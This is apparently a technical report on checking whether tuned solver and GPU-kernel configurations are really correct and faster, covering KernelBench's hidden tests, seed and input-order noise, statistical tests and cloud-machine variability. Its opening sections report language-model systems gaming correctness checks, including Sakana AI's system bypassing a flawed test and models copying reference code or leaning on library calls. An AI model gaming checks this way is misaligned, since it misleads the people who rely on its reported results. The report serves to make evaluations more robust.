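A GPU kernel usually comes with no proof that it is correct. Evaluators run it on test inputs and compare the outputs with those of a trusted program, within a tolerance, so they learn only about the inputs they try. KernelBench, a benchmark of 250 problems, checks kernels this way. For each problem, a language model gets a reference program in PyTorch, a library for neural networks, and tries to write a faster kernel that computes the same result.

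Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) strengthened these tests in *KernelBench-Verified*. They asked seven language models for five kernels per problem, ran the kernels on an Nvidia H200 GPU and kept the fastest correct one. KernelBench's standard inputs are random numbers between 0 and 1. Their hidden tests repeat each check with the inputs multiplied by 3, by 0.01 and by −1, and exclude any kernel that fails. One kernel had appeared 374 times as fast as PyTorch because it skipped a calculation that makes no difference to positive numbers, and it failed when the inputs were negative.

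Zhang and colleagues also changed the baseline. Recent Nvidia GPUs can multiply matrices faster by rounding numbers more coarsely, and PyTorch users can turn this on with one setting. The original benchmark left it off, so a kernel could gain a large speed-up just by using it. If the tolerance permits coarser rounding, the baseline should be allowed to use it too.

With both changes, the average speed-up of the best model, GPT-5.5, fell from 1.43 to 0.88, so its kernels were typically slower than PyTorch. None of the seven models averaged above 1 at any level of difficulty. Most of the fall came from the new baseline. On problems that chain several operations, it cut GPT-5.5's speed-up from 1.67 to 0.88, and the hidden tests lowered it only slightly further, to 0.85. Wrong answers mattered more on single-operation problems, where the hidden tests cut the speed-up from 1.37 to 1.17 and the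 new baseline then cut it to 0.90.

These figures don't rule out language models writing faster kernels. In a number format for which PyTorch uses the fast hardware by default, GPT-5.5 averaged 1.63 on the chained problems, with the hidden tests still applied.

When Zhang and colleagues tightened the tolerance from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁴ on the same kernels, the share of single-operation problems that GPT-5.5 solved correctly fell from 99% to 83%, but its average speed-up rose from 0.90 to 1.25. Adding up a million numbers in a different order gives a slightly different total, so the stricter tolerance rejected kernels that compute large sums, and many of those kernels were slow. An average over correct runs can therefore improve because a check removed the slow ones. To prevent this, evaluators can compare configurations on the same set of problems or, like Eggensperger and colleagues, give failures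 a bad score instead of leaving them out.

Some wrong kernels passed even the hidden tests. Two language models reviewed the code of the 453 kernels that had passed and still beat PyTorch. Both models flagged six of these kernels, and Zhang and colleagues judged four of the six to be exploits. One of the four paired the entries of two arrays wrongly, but its output was still within the tolerance because it was an average over about a billion random values. There were probably more than four wrong kernels, because one model alone flagged eight others that used invalid algebra and happened to give outputs close enough to pass.

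The two other kernels that both reviewers flagged worked only up to the array sizes in the benchmark. Zhang and colleagues accept this as legitimate specialisation, since fixed sizes let the compiler produce faster code. Their hidden tests change the values in the arrays but never the sizes. Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025) object in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* that testing a single input configuration can't identify general-purpose kernels. Both positions are reasonable, depending on what is claimed for the kernel. A company that always processes arrays of one size can use the specialised kernel, but a library developer needs a general-purpose one. Finding out whether either kind stays fast on other GPUs requires separate tests on those GPUs.

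Lange and several of his co-authors had learnt about weak checks from their own work at the Japanese company Sakana AI. In February 2025, *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) presented a system in which language models write and repeatedly revise kernels in CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform. The paper reported that the system matched or beat PyTorch on 186 of KernelBench's 250 problems, with a median speed-up of 1.52 on those, and that some operations ran at least 50 times as fast.

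Outsiders then tried to confirm the speed-ups and failed. Within days Sakana AI issued a correction, which Halfacree (2025) quotes at length in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*. The company said its system had sometimes bypassed the correctness check by exploiting a flaw in the test program, and had also exploited weaknesses in the benchmark's problems. Sakana AI apologised, said it had made the evaluation more robust and promised to revise its paper.

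In the revised work that September, Lange and colleagues ran a new version of the system on 200 of the problems. Its average speed-up was 3.13, but fell to 1.49 once they excluded problems with exploitable flaws, so including those problems had more than doubled the average. We can't infer from this how much of the February result was real, because the system and the set of problems had both changed.

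Sakana AI's published archive of about 30,000 kernels is still useful for comparison if someone screens it first. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) describes a comparison on 59 problems that started with the fastest supposedly correct kernel for each. If a review found that the kernel exploited the evaluation or merely called PyTorch, the next fastest replaced it, until one passed.

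Checks can also go inside the tuning loop. *Kevin* (Baronio, Marsella and colleagues, 2025) trained a language model to write kernels and revise them over several rounds. Each correct kernel scored 0.3 plus its speed-up, and each wrong one scored 0, however fast it was. The reward for a round also included a share of the scores from later rounds, so a wrong kernel could still receive a reward if it led to good ones. The researchers still had to add rules against other tricks, such as copying the reference program, which gives the right output without any new kernel.

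Woo, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *TritonRL*, found signs that weak checks during training do lasting harm. They examined two language models that other groups had trained to write GPU code. After that training, both models wrote more programs that left the real work to existing library code. Woo and colleagues suggest that poor checks had encouraged this shortcut. Their explanation fits a model trained on test scores better than it fits KernelLLM, one of the two, which learnt by imitating examples that may themselves have been at fault.

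### A checker or a second solver

Where a fast checker exists, it gives stronger evidence of correctness than a second solver does, because two solvers can make the same mistake. A checked solution is right even if every solver has bugs, and trusting a checked proof requires trusting only the checker.

Using a checker during tuning also keeps a second solver available for the transfer test. If an engineer uses that solver's answers to decide which configurations to keep, it no longer counts as held out. A checker has no search settings to favour, so the engineer can use it on every run.

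But checking the answers doesn't show whether a speed gain will transfer. The setting that suits one server's cache would pass every solution and proof check, and the engineer would have to time it on another processor to discover that the gain depends on that cache. The answers need checking again on that processor.

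## Repeating the test with new seeds and equivalent inputs

Before moving a tuned configuration to another tool, an engineer should measure how much its score varies between equivalent runs on the tool it was tuned on. Running the configuration several times, with new random seeds or with the same problem written in a different order, gives the noise floor, which is the size of the differences between these runs. If a gain is smaller than the noise floor, it may not have been real, so losing it on another tool means very little.

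These repeats need no new hardware or software, so it makes sense to do them first. They can't detect a specialisation or an exploit, because a configuration that suits one server's cache will suit that cache with every seed.

### Measuring the noise floor

Suppose the default configuration averages 100 seconds on the training instances. The engineer runs it four more times with new seeds and gets averages of 104, 97, 109 and 95 seconds. The slowest average is 15% above the fastest, although only the seed changed. A single run of a tuned configuration that averages 92 seconds is therefore little evidence that the tuning helped. If the tuned configuration averages between 70 and 78 seconds in each of five runs with different seeds, the seed is not a plausible explanation for the improvement.

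Reordering the constraints and renaming the variables also leave the problem unchanged. In the file format that most SAT solvers read, variables are numbers, so renaming them changes their order. Many integer-programming solvers identify variables by position, so new names may have no effect unless the positions change too. The engineer can check by counting search steps. If every repeat takes the same number, the change did not affect the search, and the repeats measure only timing noise.

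Berthold (2019), in lecture slides on testing the integer-programming solver Xpress, compares ways of producing this variation. New seeds leave average performance unchanged but vary the running times less than reordering does. But a full random reordering makes the solver slower on average, partly because the solver then uses the cache less well. He recommends cyclic shifts, which move a block of rows or columns from one end of the problem to the other and leave most neighbours together. Whichever reordering is used, the default and the tuned configuration should run on the same reordered files, so that any general slowdown affects both.

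The solver company Gurobi recommends that users with only one or two models run each model many times with different seeds. Berthold says reordered copies of a model can stand in for unseen instances from the same application, since customers very often supply a single example. These copies are a limited substitute because they all have the same costs and constraints.

The noise floor depends on the score as well as the solver. If the running time on each instance varies by about a factor of 2 from seed to seed, the geometric mean over 200 instances varies by roughly ln 2 / √200 = 0.049, or 5%. PAR10 can vary much more, because a run close to the time limit may finish with one seed and time out with another.

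Equivalent inputs also provide a free check on correctness, since the correct verdict is the same for every order.

### Why the order of the input changes the search

Most integer-programming solvers use branch and bound. The solver drops the requirement that variables be whole numbers, which leaves a much easier problem. If any of those variables come out fractional, the solver picks one and splits the problem in two. One subproblem requires the variable to be at most the whole number just below its current value, and the other requires it to be at least the whole number just above. The solver treats each subproblem the same way and discards any that can't beat the best solution found so far.

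A small example shows how the choice of variable matters:

$$\max\ x + 2y \quad \text{subject to} \quad y \le x,\quad 3x + y \le 6,\quad x, y \ge 0 \text{ and whole}$$

Without the whole-number requirement, the best solution is x = y = 1.5, with a value of 4.5. Suppose the solver splits on the variable whose fractional part is closest to one half. Here x and y tie, so the solver picks whichever comes first in the file.

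- If the file lists x first, the subproblem x ≤ 1 gives x = 1, y = 1, with a value of 3. The subproblem x ≥ 2 gives x = 2, y = 0, with a value of 2. Both solutions are whole, so the solver finishes after three problems, including the original.
- If the file lists y first, the subproblem y ≥ 2 has no solution. The subproblem y ≤ 1 gives x = 5/3, y = 1, and x is still fractional. The solver has to split again, on x, and finishes after five problems.

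Both searches find the same answer. In a real model, the solver may make thousands of such choices, and each affects those that follow.

According to Lodi and Tramontani (2013) in *Performance Variability in Mixed-Integer Programming*, mixed-integer solvers make most decisions by choosing the candidate with the best score, but no score that is quick enough to compute separates all the candidates. The linear relaxation also often has many equally good solutions, and which one the solver reaches depends on the order of the variables and on rounding. Rounding also creates and breaks ties, because two scores equal in exact arithmetic can differ in the last digit on one platform and agree on another.

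Emilie Danna showed how large the effect can be in a 2008 talk that Lodi and Tramontani credit with the first explicit report of the problem in integer programming. On a Linux machine, CPLEX 11 solved a sports-scheduling instance called 10teams without splitting it into subproblems, in 2,731 steps of its linear-programming algorithm. The same code, compiled for a machine running IBM's AIX, explored 1,426 subproblems and needed 122,948 steps.

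Better scores can reduce this variation. Danna and Lodi changed CPLEX's rule for choosing the variable to split on, so that it also counted how often splitting on a variable had led to subproblems without a solution. On models with no objective function, CPLEX became three times as fast and its running times varied 36% less. A change in variation is therefore worth reporting alongside the average gain, especially for a user with a nightly deadline.

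### How much integer-programming times vary

Lodi and Tramontani report an experiment in which SCIP, a non-commercial solver, solved each of 67 models 100 times, with the rows and columns in a new random order each time. The slowest run took 1.29 times as long as the fastest for the least variable model and 915 times as long for the most variable one. In Berthold's tests of Xpress with ten random orders, the running time varied by more than a factor of 2 for 118 of 240 instances, and by more than a factor of 10 for 30 of those. One instance took 0.02 seconds in one order and timed out in another.

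Much of this variation cancels out in a large test set. Lodi and Tramontani ran CPLEX 12.5 with two seeds on 3,121 models, and the search differed on 2,264 of them. The second seed was at least 10% faster on 581 models and at least 10% slower on 588, and the average times over the whole set were within 1% of each other. But on the 236 models where at least one run took 1,000 seconds or more, the second seed was 8% slower on average. They conclude that if the time on such hard models changes by about 10% when a new feature is added, the feature may not be the cause.

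A tuned configuration can thus look better than the default on hundreds of instances by chance. Listing the instances on which it wins is weak evidence unless the report also gives the number on which it loses and how often the default does better when rerun with a new seed.

### Tuning on one seed

Eggensperger and colleagues isolated the effect of seeds by tuning the SAT solver Saps on a single instance, a partly filled grid that must be completed without repeating a symbol in any row or column. They used the tuner SMAC and scored each configuration by its average number of search steps, which is exactly reproducible for a given seed. In separate experiments, they had SMAC evaluate every configuration on the same set of 1, 10 or 100 seeds, then tested the chosen configurations on 1,000 new seeds. They repeated each experiment ten times.

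With one seed, SMAC quickly reached the lowest training score, but the gain did not carry over to new seeds. Tuning on 10 or 100 seeds was slower but generalised better. SMAC's standard method, which tests poor configurations on few seeds and promising ones on more, was fast and gave the best results on the new seeds. The instance, build and machine were the same in training and testing, so only the change of seeds can explain why the gain was lost.

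Eggensperger and colleagues expect a configuration that fails on new seeds to fail on new instances too. They accept that a fixed seed could in principle help someone who will use that seed in all future runs, but they think the risk of misuse outweighs the benefit. Unlike instances, seeds never run out, so tests don't need to reuse them. Berthold says Xpress's developers change the seeds of their benchmark tests after every release, which prevents the solver from gradually adapting to one set.

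### Reordered SMT queries

An SMT query is a list of assertions, statements that must all hold together. Their order doesn't change the query's meaning, but it can determine whether a proof succeeds in time. Renaming a function may likewise stop a verification tool from proving something it could prove before. Amrollahi, Preiner and colleagues (2024) report in *Towards SMT Solver Stability via Input Normalization* that this instability came second when they interviewed users and ranked more than 100 complaints about SMT solvers.

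Evans, Hansen and Shorter (2026), in *Quantifying SMT Solver Instability for Formal Verification*, measured solver instability by shuffling the assertions of queries from three sources, which gave about 60,000 reordered versions. The sources were bounded model checking, which looks for program errors within a limited number of steps; symbolic execution, which follows a program's paths with unknown inputs; and the annual SMT solver competition. The researchers ran both Z3 and cvc5 with a 20-minute limit.

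If the solver finished in every order, they called the query unstable when the standard deviation of its times was at least as large as the mean, with 95% confidence. If some orders timed out, they called the query unstable when its success rate was clearly between 5% and 95%. They called a query "hard" if at least one of the two solvers had timed out on it.

| Source of queries | Selection | Unstable on cvc5 | Unstable on Z3 |
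|---|---|---:|---:|
| Bounded model checking | Random | 6% | 8% |
| Bounded model checking | Hard | 9% | 29% |
| Symbolic execution | Random | 9% | 0% |
| Symbolic execution | Hard | 7% | 1% |
| Competition | Random | 6% | 5% |
| Competition | Hard | 12% | 14% |

The low instability figures for hard queries on cvc5 don't show that it is steady, because a query that times out in nearly every order counts as unsolvable, not unstable. On the hard model-checking queries, cvc5 succeeded in only 9% of runs. The hard symbolic-execution queries were hard mainly for cvc5, since Z3 averaged 11 seconds on them. So a noise floor measured with one solver can't be assumed for another.

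Evans and colleagues propose exploiting the variation by reordering assertions to speed up the solver. For some queries, the fastest order took almost no time while the original order took nearly 16 minutes. They estimate that reordering could cut Z3's time on hard model-checking queries by as much as 38% on average. That estimate is doubtful because it matches the lower confidence limit for the standard deviation as a share of the mean, which measures how widely the times spread, not how far the fastest order falls below the average.

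Trying many orders also takes more computing time than solving the query once, so a practical method would need a rule that predicts a good order for new queries. Such a rule is a tuned encoding, and it could suit the way one build of Z3 breaks ties without helping cvc5. Evans and colleagues did not test whether the best order for one solver is also good for the other. They could do so by taking the fastest Z3 order of each query and comparing its time on cvc5 with the average cvc5 time across orders.

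### One standard order for both solvers

Amrollahi and colleagues try to remove the variation instead, by converting equivalent inputs to one standard form. Their program sorts the assertions by structure, ignoring variable names, so it treats "x < y + 2" and "a < b + 2" as alike. It separates assertions with the same structure by the roles their variables play elsewhere in the query. Then it renames the variables in order of appearance and sorts again. A perfect version exists, but it is at least as hard as deciding whether two networks have the same structure, and nobody knows an efficient general method for that. Their program therefore only approximates it, and some queries still end up in several forms.

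They shuffled and renamed each of more than 57,000 problems ten times and compared the total solving times, counting each unsolved problem as twice the 60-second limit. Standardising the inputs reduced the variation between the ten totals in every category, on both solvers. For one category on cvc5, the typical deviation fell from 286 seconds to 4. Both figures are small compared with the total of about 102,000 seconds, which again shows that differences on individual problems largely cancel out in a large set.

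An order that is much faster for Z3 can be somewhat slower for cvc5. On problems that combine equalities with linear arithmetic, without quantifiers ("for all" or "there exists"), converting to the standard form cut Z3's total time from 8,278 to 4,862 seconds and raised cvc5's from 14,927 to 16,070. Both changes are many times the typical deviation between shuffled versions. In most other categories the totals changed by only a few per cent. Nobody tuned the standard form for speed on either solver, but these results show that an order tuned on one needs testing on the other before anyone recommends it generally.

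An engineer who standardises every input, during tuning and in production, can ignore most other orderings of the same input. Standardising could hide a weakness when the claim is about a heuristic in general, because the tuned setting may suit the one order that the standardising program produces. A test of a general claim should therefore include shuffled inputs that skip the standardising step.

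### The best of a hundred equal configurations

Repeated runs matter most for the configuration that a tuner has picked as the best. Suppose a tuner tries 100 configurations, all exactly as good as the default, and the noise in each measured gain is independent and normal with a standard deviation of 5%. For each configuration taken alone, the expected gain is zero. But the tuner keeps the highest of the 100 scores. The probability that all of them lie below z standard deviations is Φ(z)¹⁰⁰, where Φ(z) is the probability for one. The expected highest value is

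$$\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} z \cdot 100\,\varphi(z)\,\Phi(z)^{99}\,dz \approx 2.51$$

where φ is the normal density. The winner therefore appears about 2.51 × 5% = 12.5% better than the default by chance alone. With 10 configurations the figure is 7.7%, and with 1,000 it is 16.2%, so a longer search adds to the illusion more and more slowly. Candidates whose scores rise and fall together produce a smaller effect.

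Running the winner again with new seeds removes this bias, because the new runs played no part in choosing it. Its expected gain in the new runs is zero, and the average of five has a standard deviation of 5% / √5 = 2.2%. Reducing the noise to 1% for all 100 configurations would take 25 runs of each, and the winner would still appear 2.5% better by chance.

Real candidates differ in their true gains. If these also vary around zero with a standard deviation of 5%, the measured gains have a standard deviation of about 7.1%. The winner then appears 17.7% better on average, and half of that improvement is real.

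This exaggeration makes the retained gain too low. If the real half of the 17.7% gain carries over completely to another machine, dividing it by the full 17.7% gives a retained gain of about 0.5, and the configuration seems to have partly failed. The divisor therefore has to be the gain measured in new runs on the tuning tool.

A benchmark that Lodi and Tramontani cite, run on 87 integer-programming models, shows that selecting seeds after the fact can make a solver look faster. Taking the fastest of five new seeds for each model, with all other settings unchanged, cut the mean time from 43.7 to 30.1 seconds for Gurobi and from 50.6 to 29.9 seconds for CPLEX.

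The same selection helps explain why about 10% of the machine-learning runs that Schneider and colleagues analysed ended worse than the default or first configuration. That share excludes the 38.5% of runs in which tuning improved the test score by less than 0.001. Longer tuning made over-tuning more likely, but the increase levelled off. Scoring each configuration on several random splits of the data, much like using several seeds, made over-tuning rarer and smaller. The scores in the study are prediction errors on fairly small datasets, so the 10% can't be applied to solvers.

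Choosing test instances can produce the same bias. Lodi and Tramontani describe an experiment in which Fischetti and Monaci selected 38 models that had taken CPLEX a long time. They then added a constraint that was always true, in nine versions that differed only in the order of the variables. Eight of the nine made CPLEX faster, by 8% to 25%. The selection had favoured models on which the default had been slow by chance, so almost any change would have helped.

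Lodi and Tramontani show that using one configuration's times to select hard models can reverse a conclusion. They switched off one of CPLEX's methods for deriving extra constraints. On models that took at least one version 1,000 seconds or more, this made CPLEX 23% slower. When they selected hard models using only the default's times, the same change appeared to make it 18% faster. Anyone who reports results on "hard instances" should therefore define hardness using all the configurations compared.

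### A paired test

Once the tuner has picked one configuration, the engineer runs it and the default on the same instances with new seeds, at least five per instance. Pairing by instance removes the large differences in difficulty between instances from the comparison. Giving both configurations the same seed helps much less, since their searches soon diverge. For each instance, the engineer averages the logarithms of each configuration's times and subtracts one average from the other, which gives one speed-up. Ten instances with ten seeds each give ten pairs, and treating them as 100 would overstate the evidence.

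Berthold recommends the Wilcoxon signed-rank test for running times. It ranks the instances by the size of the speed-up or slowdown, ignoring direction, and then adds up the ranks of the speed-ups (W₊) and of the slowdowns (W₋). If the configurations were equally good, the two sums should be similar. For N instances, the test statistic is

$$z = \frac{\min(W_-, W_+) - N(N+1)/4}{\sqrt{N(N+1)(2N+1)/24}}$$

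Suppose the tuned configuration is 2.0, 1.7, 1.5, 1.4, 1.3, 1.2, 1.1, 1.05, 0.9 and 0.8 times as fast as the default on ten instances. The two slowdowns have ranks 3 and 5, so W₋ = 8, W₊ = 47 and z = (8 − 27.5) / 9.81 = −1.99. The p-value, which is the probability of a result at least this extreme if the configurations were equally good, is just under the usual threshold of 0.05.

Timed-out runs must be treated separately because their true times are unknown. To compare how many instances each configuration solved, Berthold uses McNemar's test, which uses only the instances that one configuration solved and the other did not. If the tuned configuration alone solved b instances and the default alone solved c, the statistic is (b − c)² / (b + c). With b = 15 and c = 5, it is 5.0, which gives a p-value of about 0.025. With several seeds, the engineer can count an instance as solved if most of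 its runs finished.

An engineer who tests one configuration on new runs doesn't need to correct for the 99 that lost, but testing several finalists requires a correction for the number of finalists. Holm's method is simple and works however the tests are related. With three finalists, the smallest p-value must be at most 0.05 / 3 = 0.017, the next at most 0.05 / 2 = 0.025, and the largest at most 0.05, and the engineer stops at the first failure. If the p-values are 0.012, 0.030 and 0.049, only the configuration with 0.012 passes. The same correction applies when an engineer tests one configuration on several tools and plans to claim success on any tool where it passes.

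A small p-value doesn't show that a gain is large enough to matter. In the example with ten instances, the geometric mean speed-up is 1.25. To estimate its uncertainty, the engineer can draw ten instances at random from the ten with replacement, recompute the mean, and repeat this several thousand times. With so few instances, the middle 95% of the results form only a rough confidence interval. The tuned configuration passes if the whole interval lies above the smallest gain the engineer decided in advance to accept.

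Each held-out tool needs its own repeats, because its noise floor may differ. Rented cloud machines, for instance, add timing variation of their own.

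## Testing on other machines and processors

Two machines with the same processor model, memory size and operating system can run the same configuration at different speeds. This is common in the cloud, where customers rent virtual machines that share a physical server. Other customers' programs compete for the server's cache and memory, and a customer can't see what those programs are doing.

### Machines of the same type

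*TUNA* (Freischuetz, Kroth and Kanellis, 2025) measured this variation on Microsoft's Azure cloud by running benchmarks on more than 43,000 virtual machines over 68 weeks. Most of the machines were kept only long enough to finish the tests, so the study covered many different servers. Processor and disk speeds hardly varied, with standard deviations of at most 0.17% and 0.36% of the mean. Memory speed varied by 4.9%, and results on the cache and operating system tests varied by roughly 9% to 14%. SAT solvers spend much of their time reading formulas from cache and memory, so their solving times can vary even when processor speed is steady.

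On one of the few machines that stayed in use for the whole study, memory speed drifted slowly and varied less than it did across the short-lived machines. An engineer who measures noise on a single rented machine will therefore underestimate how much a result can change on the next one, so it is better to spread the repeats over several machines.

Some cheap virtual machines are unsuitable for tuning because they accumulate credits while idle and use them for short bursts of speed. When the disk credits ran out, the performance of the database system PostgreSQL fell by more than half, and a tuner could easily attribute the drop to the configuration it was testing.

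Eggensperger and colleagues ran hundreds of tuning runs in parallel on research clusters. The solvers' output overloaded the shared file system, and single evaluations took up to 100 times as long as they should have. Writing the output to each machine's own disk solved this. They recommend using local disks for temporary files and measuring processor time instead of elapsed time for programs that run on one core. Processor time still includes delays from a crowded cache, even if the engineer ties each solver run to its own core, because the cores share part of the cache.

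### Unstable PostgreSQL configurations

The performance of some configurations varies far more between machines than the hardware itself does. Freischuetz and colleagues tuned PostgreSQL 30 times for TPC-C, a standard order-processing benchmark. Each run tried 50 configurations on its own virtual machine, and all 30 machines were of the same type. They then ran the best configuration from each run on ten new machines of that type.

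Of the configurations that came up during tuning, 39.0% were unstable, meaning that their throughput differed widely from machine to machine. In the paper's detailed account, 13 of the 30 winning configurations were also unstable. The abstract says that up to 63.3% of winners, which would be 19 of 30, can lose 30% or more of their performance when deployed, so the two counts presumably use different criteria. The largest loss was 76.1%.

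The poor performance on some machines came from the query plan, the sequence of steps a database chooses to answer a query. Separate tests of the new machines' processors and disks gave normal results. For one TPC-C query that combines two tables, PostgreSQL predicted almost the same running time for its two best plans, but one took about 100 times as long as the other. PostgreSQL always chose the fast plan on the machines that performed well, and occasionally chose the slow one on the others. The settings involved include those that allow or forbid particular ways of searching and combining tables.

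This resembles the near-ties in integer programming, where a difference in the last digit can change the path of the search. Freischuetz and colleagues think that small differences in the machines' performance change which plan PostgreSQL chooses. Random sampling could also be a cause, because PostgreSQL estimates the cost of a plan partly from statistics on a random sample of each table's rows. Collecting new statistics several times on one machine would test this. If the plan changes there too, at least part of the instability comes from sampling, and an engineer could have found it without renting a second machine.

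An average over machines can hide such a failure. Suppose a tuned configuration doubles the default's throughput on eight machines and cuts it to 60% on the other two. The average is still 1.72 times the default, but a user who deploys the configuration on just one of these machines has a one in five chance of getting lower throughput than with the default.

### Rejecting unstable configurations during tuning

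Freischuetz and colleagues built a system, also called TUNA, that looks for instability while it tunes. It runs each configuration on one machine first, then runs the promising ones on a few more, and eventually runs the best on all ten machines in the cluster. Dropping poor configurations early avoids most of the work of testing every configuration on every machine.

For each configuration that has run on several machines, TUNA computes the relative range:

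$$\text{relative range} = \frac{\max(x) - \min(x)}{\text{mean}(x)}$$

where x stands for the measured performances. If a configuration handles 500, 450 and 530 transactions per second on three machines, the relative range is 80/493.3, or 16.2%. TUNA treats anything above 30% as unstable and halves the reported score, which steers the search away from similar configurations. For stable configurations, a statistical model uses measurements such as memory use to remove some of the machine noise, and TUNA then gives the tuner the lowest of the corrected scores.

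The 30% threshold came from a plot of 1,000 configurations, each run on ten machines. The relative ranges formed two peaks, and 30% lies in the dip between them. Freischuetz and colleagues think any threshold from 15% to 30% would be reasonable, because rejecting a good configuration by mistake does little harm when others are nearly as fast.

The number of machines matters more. If a configuration performs badly on a fraction p of machines, then n randomly chosen machines will include at least one good and one bad case with probability

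$$1 - p^n - (1-p)^n$$

If one machine in five is affected (p = 0.2), testing on three machines reveals the problem just under half the time, and testing on ten reveals it 89% of the time. If only one in twenty is affected, testing on ten reveals it 40% of the time. Freischuetz and colleagues estimate from their own data that ten machines give a 95% chance of catching every unstable configuration in a tuning run. Their estimate is for PostgreSQL on TPC-C, and a program with rarer failures would need more machines.

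The experiment compared TUNA with ordinary tuning on one machine by running the best settings from each on ten new machines. The table gives average performance, with the average standard deviation in brackets.

| Program and workload | Measure | Tuned on one machine | Tuned with TUNA |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| PostgreSQL, TPC-C | Transactions per second | 1,989 (205.7) | 1,925 (69.0) |
| PostgreSQL, TPC-C, another Azure region | Transactions per second | 2,239 (267.7) | 2,321 (113.0) |
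| PostgreSQL, TPC-H (data analysis) | Seconds | 94.5 (1.2) | 70.3 (1.3) |
| PostgreSQL, a Microsoft production workload | Seconds | 62.5 (1.26) | 33.2 (0.49) |
| NGINX web server, Wikipedia pages | Milliseconds | 46.6 (1.46) | 42.6 (0.82) |

In the first row, TUNA's configurations were slightly slower on average but far steadier, and two of the best configurations from single-machine tuning were slower than the default. The speed gains were largest on the two analysis workloads. The default took 79.4 seconds on the production workload, so tuning on one machine had achieved only about a third of TUNA's improvement.

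Both methods had eight hours in these tests, but TUNA used ten machines, so Freischuetz and colleagues repeated the TPC-C comparison with an equal number of runs. TUNA's configurations were on average 9.2% faster than the single-machine tuner's, and their standard deviation was 87.8% lower. With the extra runs, the single-machine tuner had found configurations that had higher peak performance but were even less stable, much as a longer search on one seed finds settings that suit that seed.

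Noise also slows the search. In a separate experiment, Freischuetz and colleagues added artificial noise to measurements from isolated machines. With 5% noise, the tuner needed 100 configurations to reach a level it reached after 40 without the added noise.

TUNA trades some speed for stability. Switching off its penalty for unstable configurations raised average throughput on TPC-C from 2,572 to 2,810 transactions per second, but also raised the standard deviation from 54.8 to 550.8. On Redis, a program that keeps its data in memory, TUNA's configurations responded 1.7% more slowly than the default, but none crashed, whereas the default crashed in 8% of runs. Three of the configurations chosen by tuning on a single machine crashed in 30% of runs on average because they used too much memory.

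The same problem appeared on physical machines not shared with other customers. On CloudLab, a research cluster, eight of the ten configurations chosen by tuning on a single machine were unstable, while all of those chosen by TUNA were stable. Freischuetz and colleagues tuned again on CloudLab for this test, so the result shows that their method works on other hardware but not whether a configuration tuned on Azure would keep its gain there.

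### Three SAT solvers on two processors

Eggensperger and colleagues tested whether changing the processor affects which tuned solver is best out of Clasp, Lingeling and Minisat-HACK-999ED, a modified MiniSat. They tuned these three SAT solvers on instances generated from random circuits, once on Amazon's cloud (AWS) and once on a cluster at the University of Freiburg.

The Amazon machines had 2.4 GHz Intel processors with 30 MB of shared cache, and the Freiburg machines had 2.6 GHz Intel processors with 20 MB. Both ran the same version of Ubuntu Linux with the same memory limit. The researchers built the libraries into each solver's program file, so different library versions could not affect the results. On each system they ran the tuner SMAC 12 times per solver, picked the configuration with the best training score, and measured its PAR10 on test instances on that system.

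| Solver | PAR10 on AWS | Rank on AWS | PAR10 in Freiburg | Rank in Freiburg |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Minisat-HACK-999ED | 187 | 1 | 205 | 2 |
| Clasp | 215 | 2 | 193 | 1 |
| Lingeling | 231 | 3 | 208 | 3 |

The top two solvers swapped ranks between Amazon and Freiburg. An engineer who tuned on Amazon would have chosen the modified MiniSat, which was not the best choice in Freiburg.

The table alone is weak evidence, because each solver's configuration came from a separate search on each system. The winner in Freiburg was only 6% ahead. Eggensperger and colleagues point out that the best result from 12 tuning runs can vary, and that the exact numbers might change if someone repeated the experiment. They did not have enough computing time on Amazon to repeat it.

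They took the configurations tuned on Amazon and ran them on the Freiburg cluster. The modified MiniSat, which had ranked first on Amazon, was slower than both other solvers on the cluster. This is the more convincing test because only the system changed. They conclude that the ranking of tuned solvers depends on the hardware. But they give no scores for this test or for the default configurations, so we can't calculate how much of each solver's gain from tuning remained on the cluster.

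They also cite a preliminary 2014 study in which Geschwender and colleagues found that configurations tuned in the cloud could perform well on another machine. The two results are compatible because, when three solvers are within about 25% of each other, a modest change in speed can reorder them even if each keeps most of its improvement over the default. The 2014 result may be enough to decide whether tuning in the cloud is worthwhile, but choosing between solvers requires comparing them on the production machine.

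Not every solver is sensitive to hardware, and an engineer can check this before starting a long tuning run. If 20 randomly chosen configurations rank almost identically on the production machine and a cheaper one, the cheaper one is probably safe for tuning. The engineer should still test the selected configuration on the production machine, since the fastest configurations may depend on the hardware in ways that typical ones don't.

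### How cache size can reverse a gain

Many SAT solvers are designed to make good use of the cache, so a tuned setting may make the solver slower than the default on a processor with a smaller cache.

It helps to separate the number of search steps from the time per step. If the default takes n_D steps of τ_D seconds each, and the tuned configuration takes n_T steps of τ_T seconds, the logarithm of the speed-up is

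$$\ln\frac{D}{T} = \ln\frac{n_D}{n_T} + \ln\frac{\tau_D}{\tau_T}$$

On a second processor, the same compiled solver with the same seed normally takes the same number of steps. The first term then stays fixed, and any change in the gain comes from the second. (This fails if the solver makes decisions by the clock or runs several threads at once.)

Suppose the default configuration keeps 12 MB of learnt formulas and needs a billion steps, while the tuned configuration keeps 24 MB and needs 700 million because the extra formulas rule out more of the search. For simplicity, assume each step is one read from a random place in this data, which takes 15 nanoseconds from the cache and 90 from main memory.

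With a 30 MB cache, both configurations fit, and every step takes 15 nanoseconds. The tuned configuration finishes in 70% of the default's time. With a 20 MB cache, the default still fits, but only five sixths of the tuned configuration's data does. Its average step now takes

$$\tfrac{5}{6} \times 15 + \tfrac{1}{6} \times 90 = 27.5 \text{ nanoseconds}$$

and the whole run takes 0.7 × 27.5 / 15 = 1.28 times as long as the default. The retained gain is −0.70, although the setting still saves 300 million steps.

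The cache sizes in this example are those of the Amazon and Freiburg processors, but cache size may not explain the reversed ranking, because the processors also differed in design and clock speed, and only the Amazon machines were virtual. Most processors can count cache misses, the reads that have to go to slower memory. If the modified MiniSat had far more misses per step in Freiburg than on Amazon, and Clasp did not, the cache would be a likely cause.

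The number of simultaneous runs also matters. Eight solver runs on a Freiburg processor share its 20 MB of cache, or about 2.5 MB each. If an engineer tunes with all eight cores busy and the firm later runs one solver at a time, each run has more cache than it did during tuning, even on the same machine. Tests should therefore use the number of simultaneous runs expected in production.

### Different GPU designs

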